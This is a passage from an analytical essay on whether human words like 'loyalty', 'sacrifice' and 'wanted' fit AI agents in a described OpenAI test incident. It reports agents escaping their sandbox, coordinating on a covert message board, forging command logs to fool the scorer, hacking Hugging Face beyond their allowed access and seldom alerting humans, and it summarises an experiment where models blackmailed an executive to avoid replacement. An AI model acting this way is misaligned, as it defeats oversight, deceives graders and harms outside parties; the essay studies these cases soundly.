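| Emotional | PHASEONE10841 was delighted by this underground brotherhood it had created. |

The message board is enough to confirm the functional version. The intentional version needs more, and there is good evidence for it. Cheung quotes the agent's chain of thought about using the storage to communicate: "other agents may solve same or related tasks". The agent then asked for help and went on to cooperate with PHASEONE[big], which had the same task, as we would expect if it wanted help.

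Claims about agents' beliefs can also be factually wrong, and some can be checked against the record. The historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in a short retelling posted the day after Patel's essay, wrote that the agents who set traps to spy on the scorer "knew this would cost them their own score". But as far as anyone can tell, the first agents to try this accepted only some extra risk of failing.

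"Delighted" is harder to check. Patel follows his sentence with a line of the agent's reasoning, all in curly braces, that begins with the word "Excitement" in square brackets. In Wijk and colleagues' report, curly braces mark a paraphrase, so we don't know what the agent actually wrote. The investigators wrote that agents "expressed" excitement, which describes the agents' words, while Patel's "became giddy" is a claim about their state.

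One could try to keep the word "delighted" by defining it without reference to feeling, as Gowers does with "want". An agent might then count as delighted by company if finding other agents made it seek out more of them, even when they were no use for its task. Nobody has shown that PHASEONE10841 behaved this way, and it had a practical reason to want other agents around.

The other words in the sentence need separate evidence. "Underground" is well supported, because one agent called the board a "covert mailbox" in its reasoning. "Brotherhood" suggests loyalty, which shows when an agent gives something up for others, but PHASEONE10841 gave up almost nothing by sharing its notes.

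Patel's essay also uses the word "brave", which can be wrong even if we take the agents' reasoning at face value. A brave person thinks there is something to lose. EARLY[big] called its sacrifice rational because it thought its own prospects were already close to zero, so by its own account it was not being brave. The word may better fit an agent like 53927, which volunteered after an open warning, but we don't know what it thought about the danger.

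Praise raises a similar problem. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the name of an agent that had declined to join the attack, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". The agent had concluded that another agent was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face. We can say that it recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but calling it virtuous means expecting it to refuse in other situations too. The agent was also a single run of a model, and most of that model's other runs joined in, so it is unclear whether the virtue would belong to the run or the model.

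## The case that human terms mislead

Most of the critics accept nearly everything Patel reports about July but object to the words he uses. Their reasons are largely unrelated, so an answer to one critic often doesn't answer another. Some think human terms imply that software has feelings. Some think the terms hide the training that produced the behaviour, or the company that failed to stop it. A few worry that researchers may write a human story into an experiment and then report it as a finding.

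### Feelings that come in with the words

Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, went through Patel's essay almost phrase by phrase. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of Seth's post in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Patel had guessed that being stuck on a task felt to an agent like a week of banging its head against a wall. Seth answers that agents do not experience time, or anything else. He rejects "giddy with excitement", but also "discovered", "assumed" and "wanted". On whether the agents truly sacrificed themselves or were doomed anyway, he answers "Neither", because he says they are not conscious or alive.

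Seth thinks such language does harm in three ways. It draws attention away from the poor isolation and testing that let the hack happen, it makes people misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and it encourages calls for AI rights on the grounds that agents might die or suffer. Others have argued the first two points at greater length, but the third is his own subject. In January, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) had argued that consciousness is more likely a property of living things than of computation. Seth warned that if we gave AI systems rights, we might be unable to turn them off even when they act against our interests.

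Events in July give this worry some substance. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Someone who believed that stopping a run meant killing somebody might well take longer to act. But this is a reason to avoid human terms only if that belief is false. If agents could suffer, people would be right to hesitate, and Seth accepts in the same essay that conscious machines would have moral status.

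Seth's position on feelings is well supported in the case of this incident, because nothing in the transcripts shows that an agent felt anything. Goedecke objects that Seth's arguments don't establish his claim that AI sentience is "vanishingly unlikely". But a critic of Patel needs only the weaker claim that there is no good evidence of AI sentience.

The rest of Seth's list is harder to defend. Unlike "giddy", words such as "assumed" and "wanted" needn't refer to feelings, and Gowers's definition of "want" explicitly excludes feelings. Goedecke gives the example of Hamlet, who we can say wants justice even though he is only words on a page. The example is imperfect, since Hamlet does only what Shakespeare wrote, while the agents did many things that nobody wrote for them.

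Seth's remark that agents do what their code tells them to do has the same problem. It is true, but the code that OpenAI's engineers wrote mostly multiplies numbers, and it would run just as well with a model that had never learned to cheat. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that nobody can simply read as a list of instructions. Even the parameters don't determine what a single run will do. Some copies of the same model joined the attack on Hugging Face and others refused, and someone who knew only that agents follow their code could not have predicted either.

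One reply, in the forum post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, is that the same reasoning would rule out such talk about people, who in a strict sense are also doing calculations. Seth can resist this reply about feelings, since each of us knows from our own case that at least one human has them. The reply is stronger for goals, which we attribute to other people mainly because of what they do.

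The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes a subtler version of the objection in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. She borrows the critic Steven Poole's word "unspeak", which means a term with an unstated argument built into it, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians. She thinks "civilization" is unspeak when applied to the agents, because readers picture motives and a kind of society before anyone has established that there were any. She adds that a scientist could describe a virus in Patel's style, since an infection is also complex and coordinated.

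Olson rightly says the agents' behaviour doesn't require loyalty or fear of death, and the virus comparison illustrates this well. It works less well for goals. Some agents read the ExploitGym paper and spent days on a new plan because of it, which a virus could not do. Olson prefers OpenAI's explanation, which she calls "less cinematic" and describes as reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication. OpenAI also lists a fourth item, that agents adopted goals from one another.

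Shortened quotations can mislead as much as single words. Olson cites a line from Patel's essay as "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice", which suggests that the agent's gut favoured the sacrifice. The line seems to come from KAM1196A's reasoning, where the gut feeling was against the sacrifice and the reasons for it were "continuity and fairness".

### Why people see minds in moving shapes

People read intentions into things on very little evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in terms of geometry. Nearly all the others wrote about people, and many told a connected story, typically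 one in which the large triangle bullies and chases the other two.

Heider and Simmel made the film by shifting cut-outs a little between frames, so the shapes had no intentions of their own. A vivid impression of intention, even one that almost every viewer shares, is therefore poor evidence that the intention exists. It isn't evidence against it either, because the same students would have told a similar story about a film of three real people. To tell real intention from apparent intention, we would have to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior adapts. The large triangle would have followed the same path straight through the door if someone had blocked it, whereas the agents looked for another method when one of theirs failed in July.

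With language models, the impression often persists in people who know better, including Wright. Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, that the brain treats fluent, responsive speech as good evidence of an agent because, throughout human evolution, only living beings with bodies to maintain could produce it. Knowing how a chatbot works doesn't stop the brain from doing this.

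Macrine derives the testable prediction that how human a system seems should depend on the signals it gives, regardless of what people believe it is. If so, Seth's reminders that agents are software won't change much, and Macrine recommends redesigning interfaces instead of educating users. The effect may have been especially strong for the July agents, because most readers read about them in Patel's fluent English rather than in the agents' own clipped notes.

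Animal psychologists faced the same temptation long before AI. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that psychologists should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His fox terrier Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him poke his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then take weeks to learn to do it without fumbling. A visitor who saw only the result might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

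Under the canon, we should attribute what the agents did in July to learned habits or the imitation of human text, rather than loyalty, wherever those explanations are sufficient. Morgan ranked explanations from lower to higher, with trial and error near the bottom and reasoning near the top. But an explanation isn't more likely to be true just because it ranks lower, which is a known weakness of the canon. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty.

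With AI, it isn't even clear which faculties are higher and which are lower. Simple game-playing programs pursued goals, at least outwardly, decades before any program could write a convincing page of English, even though pursuing a goal sounds like a higher faculty than copying text.

### Training, scores and the race between companies

The economist Christian Catalini thinks the agents' behaviour, like Tony's trick, looks different once you know how it was learned. Axios quotes him as seeing no evil intent in the agents, only models solving the problem "we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on", meaning the one they were trained again and again to score well on in standard tests. Catalini thinks money drives this training. In a passage that Wright quotes, he argues that AI researchers are in a race, and that anything that delays better models, including security, works against their organisations'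 strongest incentive. Justin Cappos similarly argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that a company has little reason to add safety controls if its rivals don't.

Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, places more of the blame on the scoring. Training can only reward or punish what the scoring program detects. Developers can have another agent examine a model's proposed action and estimate its effects beforehand, or they can let the model act and grade only the result, which tells them little about side effects. In practice they combine the two. By her account, the agents took undesirable actions that improved their score and that nobody noticed, which required no malice.

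Her account fits what OpenAI found in the model's training better than it fits the July test. In one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead used a security hole to copy the original, and got a high reward for it. The July test didn't train the agents or reward their later efforts, so they must have already had the habit.

The race between companies explains why OpenAI might run such a test with weak security, but not why agent 53927 volunteered for an experiment that could end its run. A model that had learned only to raise its own score would have no obvious reason to volunteer, so anyone who attributes the behaviour to training also has to say which training produced it.

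A complete history of the training would not tell us what the agents are like now. Our taste for sugar comes from ancestors who did well by eating ripe fruit, but someone who reaches for cake still wants it. Training may have given the model a goal or only habits that look like one, and Catalini's explanation is compatible with both.

The difference matters for his own complaint that human terms point to "the wrong solution". If the model learned only particular tricks, engineers may be able to remove them by fixing the tests that rewarded them. But if it learned to pass tests by whatever means it can find, it will probably find new tricks in the next test.

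Some security experts drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same facts. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, denies that the AI had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Oli Buckley of Loughborough University similarly said that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts Buckley's facts but thinks they should not reassure us. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI given the job of making paperclips also sticks to its objective, and it causes a catastrophe by pursuing that objective relentlessly.

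Woodward's summary also leaves out the break-in at another firm, which nobody had asked for. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that this was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test. At least one agent wrote in its chain of thought that its instructions were to "exploit target, not external HF" (Hugging Face). It paused, but carried on once another agent had posted "GO" on the board.

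### Who gets the blame

Many critics care more about who was in charge of the agents than about what the agents were. Dooms writes that anthropomorphism shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is blunter in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says OpenAI skipped basic engineering, and that it is convenient for the company if people believe its models have intentions, because the models then look both unstoppable and responsible for what happened.

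*'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) applies the AI researcher Kate Crawford's term "accountability laundering" to cases like this. Crawford was describing a wider problem, in which the designer of an AI system, the company that deploys it, its business client and its user can each say that responsibility isn't settled yet. Describing an agent as having a mind of its own gives them one more party to blame.

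In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, the writer Eryk Salvaggio supports the charge by listing OpenAI's decisions. He says the company switched off the model's safety mechanisms, gave it impossible tasks with no way to quit, left open a route through the storage system from which agents fetched software, and then didn't monitor the test. He uses the phrase "system from nowhere" for accounts that describe a technology and leave out the people who designed it. He also dislikes the figure of 1,200 agents, since nearly all of them were the same model. Running it a thousand times, he points out, can provide a thousand chances to catch a mistake or just repeat the same mistake each time.

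OpenAI's own account supports much of this. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the company's network. The staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI had programs that monitor chains of thought but did not run them on these tests. It says the programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

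After the incident, OpenAI also measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that the company uses for ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. So the model's behaviour depended heavily on the setup people chose for it.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the engineer Vivek Haldar also identifies a more basic lapse, which is that agents could tamper with the records of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, though always on a small scale. Haldar recommends the standard security practice of keeping the record somewhere the agent cannot write to.

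Some of the charges go too far. OpenAI describes its safeguards as reduced, not absent, and some agents refused to take part. The agents escaped a tested sandbox by combining previously unknown security holes, which weakens Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. Her argument is stronger for monitoring, because an alarm can go off even if nobody knows how the agents got out.

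But one can accept nearly all of this and still use human terms. Goedecke asks us to imagine that overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face. We would blame OpenAI without first having to prove that interns have no minds of their own. The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, says he used to see value in avoiding human terms, for the same reason as the critics. He now thinks companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour without fully controlling it. Hobbhahn is willing to call the behaviour rogue, and he still tells the company, "You have to be able to contain it."

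Goedecke's comparison is incomplete because an employer or a court can punish an intern, who can then bear part of the blame, but nobody can fine an agent. No one bears whatever share of the blame people assign to the agent. Experiments could test whether human terms lead people to assign it blame. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, the philosopher Mariana Lins Costa (2026) cites research in which people more readily forgave service robots that seemed to have feelings. But someone can forgive a robot and still sue its maker. Weeks of headlines about rogue AI did not stop Alabama's attorney general from subpoenaing OpenAI in August.

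Avoiding human terms can also mislead. Hurley reproduces an exchange in which Matthew Kenney wrote that people avoid these terms because they shift blame away from the company. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied that anyone who thinks of these systems only as tools will assume they are more passive than they are. Staff who believe they are testing a passive tool have little reason to watch it overnight, and the critics fault OpenAI for failing to keep watch.

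### When the words get into the experiment

Shevlin's colleague Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants AI safety researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" to stay rigorous. Costa goes further, arguing that human terms affect how researchers build their tests as well as how they describe the results.

Her main example is an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers gave various models the role of "Alex", an AI that oversees the email of a fictional company. Alex learns from the messages that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the replacement. The highest rate was 96%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

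Costa objects that the researchers had written the story to end this way. By their own account, they kept revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely and tried to imply that blackmail was the only way for the model to protect its goals. In one version, Kyle and his boss were both out of reach until the shutdown, so Alex had almost no way to argue against it. The role also matters, because a model that writes as a named employee will tend to continue the text as a person would, and people in human writing usually try to survive.

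Costa thinks a "blackmail rate" of 96% suggests that something in the model chose blackmail 96 times out of 100. She would instead ask how probable a blackmail email is as the continuation of this particular story. The number is the same either way, but her wording is better because readers are less likely to expect 96% in other situations. It doesn't show that the model had no goal. These models produce everything by predicting what comes next, including a working attack on a server, so knowing how the text was produced doesn't let us determine whether a goal shaped it.

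Costa's second example is weaker. Anthropic put a model called "Claudius" in charge of a small office shop, with instructions that made it the owner and gave it a business address. After a month it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Costa points out that the set-up mixed truth and fiction, since employees of the testing company secretly played the wholesalers. She argues that Claudius's claims were therefore "coherent" with an incoherent situation. But sensible answers would have been coherent with it too, so coherence doesn't explain why Claudius made these claims instead.

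Her complaint about scripted tests doesn't fit what happened in July very well, because nobody at OpenAI had written a story about loyal comrades into ExploitGym. But the agents wrote one for each other. A recruit could read about a collective, promises and permadeath before it decided what to do, and that text became part of the context it was continuing. To find out how much this mattered, researchers would have to give agents the same request in neutral words.

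Costa also distrusts the word "agentic". Engineers first used it for a technical arrangement, and she thinks it prepared them to find agency in the results. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, had warned his colleagues about such names fifty years earlier, when programmers liked to label parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. *wishful mnemonics* (levon003, 2023) repeats a passage from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in which McDermott writes that a researcher who does this is begging the question and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead call his program's main loop G0034 and see whether he can persuade anyone that G0034 carries out any part of understanding.

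We can apply McDermott's test to "sacrifice" by replacing the word with G0034, defined as an agent putting its own run at risk to get information that only other agents will be able to use. For G0034, recruiters sought out agents that had little budget left, and several of those that agreed thought they were poisoned. Agent 49903 prepared a G0034 but dropped it when the risk to its own submission looked too high. We can still report all of this under the new name, which doesn't imply that the agents cared about one another. Anyone who claims that they did needs evidence for it.

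### If the agents did have goals

If evidence showed that the July agents had goals, Seth would have been wrong to strike out "wanted" along with "giddy". Catalini might not have to retract anything, because an agent can want to pass a test without wanting to escape or to sacrifice itself.

Seth's objection to "giddy", "felt" and "died" would still hold. Costa's complaint about the Alex experiment would too, because a model's choice in a story with only two options is weak evidence of what it would pursue elsewhere. Catalini and Dooms could still argue that the goals came from training, and that competing companies have little reason to slow down and check what their training rewards. The case against OpenAI would be stronger, because a company has more reason to isolate and monitor a system it builds if that system has its own goals.

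## The case that the motives may be alien behind human language

An agent could have motives unlike any human's and still describe them in ordinary English. When KAM1196A wrote about fairness and honouring a commitment, it may have had something like those motives. But it learned to write from human text, so it would probably have used the same words for a motive no human has.

Suppose training has given a model the habit of posting its findings to any storage it shares with others, because doing so used to raise its score. If the model then writes down a reason for posting, it will probably say it wants to help, because that is what people who share their knowledge usually say in human writing. Such a statement is good evidence of loyalty only if loyal agents are much more likely to write it than other agents are. If loyal agents wrote about helping their peers 90% of the time, and agents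 with only the habit did so 80% of the time (both figures are invented), the statement should raise a reader's confidence in loyalty from 50% to only about 53%.

Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) describes mathematics as the true language of these models and English as the way they communicate with the outside world. This contrast is too sharp, because an agent's written reasoning goes back into the model as input. But it helps explain why the message board looked so much like people talking.

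Patel compared the agents to an alien species to defend describing them in human terms. We could certainly say that such aliens cooperate, keep secrets and divide up work, but we would be rash to conclude that they do so out of loyalty, or that they would keep doing it wherever loyal humans would. The comparison therefore supports describing the agents' behavior in human terms, but not attributing human motives to them.

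### A robot's religion and a daydreamer

The writer Venkatesh Rao uses two short stories to make a similar point, in an essay he wrote with AI assistance. In Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941), a robot called QT-1, or Cutie, runs a solar power station. It decides that the station's energy converter is a god, which it calls the Master, and rejects what the humans tell it about its origins. It still runs the station perfectly, because serving the Master happens to require what the humans want done.

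Cutie's religion guides its work well but is wrong about why the work succeeds. Rao thinks words such as "peer" and "sacrifice" may have had a similar role in July. If an agent writes that it should help its peers and then posts its findings, useful information spreads whether or not the agent has anything like solidarity. That success also gives the agent no reason to doubt its stated motive.

In James Thurber's "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty" (1939), a man driving his car imagines that he commands a navy hydroplane and, when he passes a hospital, that he is a great surgeon. Only the car and the hospital are real. Rao thinks Patel did something similar. Agents did leave notes that later agents used, which resembles inheritance, but Patel's history also attributes loyalty, ambition and mortality to them, which nobody had observed.

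Rao accuses the agents of the same thing, because they built an elaborate theory of poisoned runs on a passage in the ExploitGym paper. This comparison is less convincing because the agents' instructions also supported the theory.

People who expect AI to be dangerous can also read too much into its behaviour. Rao's example is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who saw signs of functional decision theory in the cooperation between copies. An agent that follows this theory chooses, roughly, as if it were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. It might give up its run because it would want its copies to do the same in its position. That motive would be fairly alien, since no human has hundreds of copies to choose for. But Rao points out that learned teamwork, playing a role or ordinary reciprocity could produce the same behaviour.

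Asimov's story shows that a useful narrative can be false, but it doesn't show that the agents' narrative was false. We know Cutie is wrong because the human characters know where the robot came from and what the converter does. Rao acknowledges that nobody has comparable knowledge of HPIM.

### The model as an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offered another way to use human words such as "wants" without attributing human motives to the model, which is to apply them to a character the model plays. A company gives the model an opening text that describes, say, a helpful assistant, and the model continues it with what such a character would plausibly say.

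"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because the model doesn't settle on a character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, for example, it doesn't choose an object at the start. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers, but it may name a different one that also fits if the reply is regenerated.

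In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which most characters who say "I" are people who want to live. The model plays such a character but has no goals itself. The character could take itself to be a set of servers, a single conversation or all the copies now running, and it would try to preserve whichever of these it identified with. An agent that gave up its run in July might therefore have been playing a character that identified with the whole group and would see the end of one run as a small loss.

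In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan notes that this framing lets us use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". But the July agents are a hard case for it. The original account was about models that had only learned to predict text, and it included a warning that reinforcement learning might break down the distinction between the model and its characters. Shanahan and colleagues also conceded that when a model can use tools, the difference between playing someone who acts for himself and really acting for oneself starts to look "a little moot". The July agents could act in this way, and they broke into Hugging Face whether or not they were playing a role.

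Some philosophers would say the agents literally have desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have both beliefs and desires under a wide range of accounts of what these are. Many accounts define a desire by its role in producing behaviour, so an agent can have one without resembling us inside. Someone who thinks desires also require an inner organisation like ours can still disagree.

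How deeply a model adopts a role seems to depend on how it came to play it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed things we now know to be false. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

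A large model trained on 300 answers written in character played the part convincingly, but the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards true. Instructions to play the part also changed what the model said much more than what it seemed to represent as true. A more thorough method, which included training the model to describe itself as the character, moved the beliefs by 0.12. After this training, the model stood by them 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the lighter training.

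The agents picked up much of their talk of a "collective" by reading the board, which is more like receiving instructions than like being trained. The experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues therefore suggests that this talk may have changed little inside the model, while any habits of cooperation from training could go deeper. But the experiment studied beliefs about facts, not goals, and the researchers warn that their probe may detect something other than belief.

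In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, make the best argument against alien motives. They argue that a model learns from human text to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and reasoning about the assistant as if it were a person is a sensible way to predict what it will do.

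They are unsure how much this leaves out. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the model has inscrutable goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, the model runs the assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals at all. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve something that is not the goal of any of them, such as keeping users engaged. If training had taught the model to play a devoted teammate whenever that raised its score, a router could explain the loyal language in July without loyalty or a shoggoth.

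One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that training can affect more than the character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the assistant would get an easy probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across similar messages, the version that had only learned to predict text usually chose the two outcomes about equally often. The trained model favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, even when writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the matter, and they expect that much more training could create goals outside any character. Little is public about how OpenAI trained HPIM, so we can't tell how far it had moved from the characters in human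 text.

### Where the agents least resembled people

Agents often understood messages that would have baffled a human newcomer. PHASEONE10841's first request on the board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant no part of the target software used the output of the faulty code. Other agents quickly worked out how to reply. Wijk and colleagues suspect the agents could follow such messages because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks.

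Copies can also have the same idea independently. On the evening of 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent invented the mailbox, apparently without having seen the first, and this time the idea spread. If two people had the same unusual custom, we would take it as a sign that one had learned it from the other, but when two copies of a model do, it may just mean that the model tends to produce that idea.

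The agents' attitude to the end of a run is also unusual. Agent 49903 weighed its options in percentages, and EARLY[big] weighed them in terms of its remaining "utility". Another agent was preparing a report that would reach the board after the agent had submitted. In the investigators' paraphrase, it noted that it wouldn't see the result after it exited, and it treated this as a practical detail. But every run was going to end, so it makes sense to treat the remaining budget as something to use, as a person with an hour left on a rented computer would. The language seems cold mainly to readers who already think of the end of a run as a death. KAM1196A's "gut" reaction was less detached, although that too may be borrowed language.

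A single run often used "we" for itself, as in "board helps others but we don't need", much as mathematicians write "we" in papers they wrote alone, so the word is easy to misread as the voice of a group. It is harder to say who the "others" were, since nearly all of them ran on the same model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes a debate about whether an AI's identity belongs to the single running instance, the character it plays or the underlying model. If it belongs to the model, an agent that ended its run to help a copy was more like someone who gives up an evening to make the next day easier. The agents' reasoning doesn't fit this view very well, though. EARLY[big] weighed a gain "for team" against "our chance", so it treated its own run as having separate interests.

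The agents also almost never thought of telling a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered reporting the cheating or the attack, and none of these agents reported it. One noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and wrote (raw) "We can notify? No user." Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. One of these saw a private key in some logs and asked the other agents for urgent containment.

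Among 1,300 people, we would expect more than a handful to at least consider calling for help. But these 1,300 agents did not decide independently. If a model is very unlikely to think of calling for help, nearly all its copies will stay silent without agreeing to. The search also covered only agents that had used the board, and they had no obvious person to contact. Their silence doesn't show that they chose other agents over humans, because hardly any of them considered the choice.

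The investigators also found very little reasoning by the agents about how to avoid detection by people. Agents worked hard to forge the record of their commands because they expected the scorer to read it, but they described the forgeries openly in their chains of thought. Because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, the investigators suspect that agents may have learned to disregard scorers that read them.

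On one interpretation, the agents had an inhumanly narrow view of their situation, in which little mattered except the grader. Someone who cheats in an exam worries about the examiner, but also about friends, parents and perhaps the police. The agents' narrow view would explain why they confessed openly and why they didn't alert anyone. But they did have some other concerns. One agent had access to a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and held back because of what the investigators paraphrase as "huge ethical risks", though it went on using other stolen credentials.

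### Did the agents think they were a swarm?

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes more specifically that the agents came to think of themselves as parts of a group. It builds on *The Artificial Self*, in which Douglas and colleagues found that a model can identify with its current session, its character or its whole family of models. They also found that a conversation can change which of these the model identifies with, and that this affects what the model does.

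According to this proposal, an agent that reads messages addressed to members of a swarm starts to see itself as one. It then writes similar messages, which have the same effect on the next agent. Members of a swarm would be expected to imitate one another, accept tasks that don't help them and put the group first. The motive would be hard to compare with anything human, because the agent would have changed its idea of what it was as well as whom it cared about.

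The agents used the word "swarm", but seldom clearly for themselves. One wrote that its "task environment seems swarm", and another that it was exposing credentials "to swarm". A third considered keeping a method off the board "to avoid swarm and service patch", so it saw the swarm as a group that might get in its way. The line closest to the proposal is "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", which Rao quotes from OpenAI's material.

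A commenter on the post suggested that the agents expected help in return. One agent reasoned that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a general solution if somebody had time to spare. The post's author agreed that reciprocity explains this better, though both explanations could be partly right.

The post suggests checking whether agents' language became more collective over time, and whether the agents that used such language deferred more to the group. Researchers could check both in the transcripts, but a correlation wouldn't show that the language caused the deference. Agents already inclined to cooperate may have spent more time on the board and picked up its vocabulary there.

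### What different motives would predict

Calling the motives alien explains nothing by itself. If the word applies equally to an agent that gives up its run, one that refuses and one that changes its mind, it doesn't help us predict what the next agent will do. It becomes useful only when someone names a motive and says what an agent with that motive would do in new circumstances.

The agents' stated reasons suggest several possible motives. The investigators had an AI agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour for joining. By its count, 97 said they wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

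Three motives would fit much of this language. An agent might want to pass its own task by any means, and help others because their work could help it. It might care about the success of other copies of its model. Or it might obey anyone who assigns work. The three would lead to different behaviour if the situation changed.

| Change | Passing its own task | Regard for copies | Following assignments |
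|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the others learn can help its own task | Stops helping | Keeps helping | Helps if told to |
| The other agents run on a different model | Helps as before | Helps less | Follows them as before |
| Nobody asks for help or assigns work | Helps if its own task may benefit | Offers help | Keeps to its original task |
| A coordinator tells it to withhold something that other copies need | Agrees if its own task doesn't suffer | Resists | Agrees |

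None of the three explanations covers everything that happened in July. The agents that sent reports after their runs had ended could not use the results, which counts against the idea that they cared only about passing their own tasks. Nobody had told 49903 to invent those reports, so following assignments can't be the whole explanation either. But 49903 put its own submission first when the risk grew, and other agents, including KAM1196A and the one that resumed its attack after another agent posted "GO", gave great weight to orders.

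Regard for copies is the hardest motive to test with this record, because nearly every agent on the board ran on HPIM. About one transcript in ten came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators' data could show whether HPIM agents helped Sol agents less. But the agents may not have known which model they were dealing with.

Rao proposes experiments that would change one condition at a time. Researchers could tell some agents that the others are copies of themselves and tell the rest that they are not. Agents that care about their copies should behave differently in the two groups, while agents that simply follow assignments should behave the same in both. Researchers could also describe the other agents as competitors, or remove social vocabulary such as "collective" and "sacrifice" and keep the facts. If agents stopped taking risks for one another without that vocabulary, they had probably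 picked up a role from the messages. If they continued, the motive would not depend on the human language they used to describe it.

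## Whether costs and payoffs alone explain the sacrifices

Biologists call an animal's act altruistic if it reduces the number of offspring the animal can expect to have and increases the number another animal can expect. A bird that gives an alarm call may draw a hawk's attention to itself and save the rest of the flock, and the definition applies whether or not the bird cares about them.

We can define sacrifice among the July agents in the same way, without referring to loyalty, as an act that lowers an agent's own chance of passing and raises the chances of others. But we must still choose whether to count the act's real effects or the ones the agent expected. Biologists count real effects. By that standard, the July agents mostly lowered their own chances without helping others, so only the effects they expected can explain why they did it.

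### Hamilton's rule

Altruism was a puzzle for evolutionary theory because altruists leave fewer offspring, so natural selection should gradually remove them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out that an animal's relatives carry many of the same genes. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can therefore spread, even at a cost to the helper, if

r × b > c

Here the helper loses c offspring, its relative gains b, and r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins).

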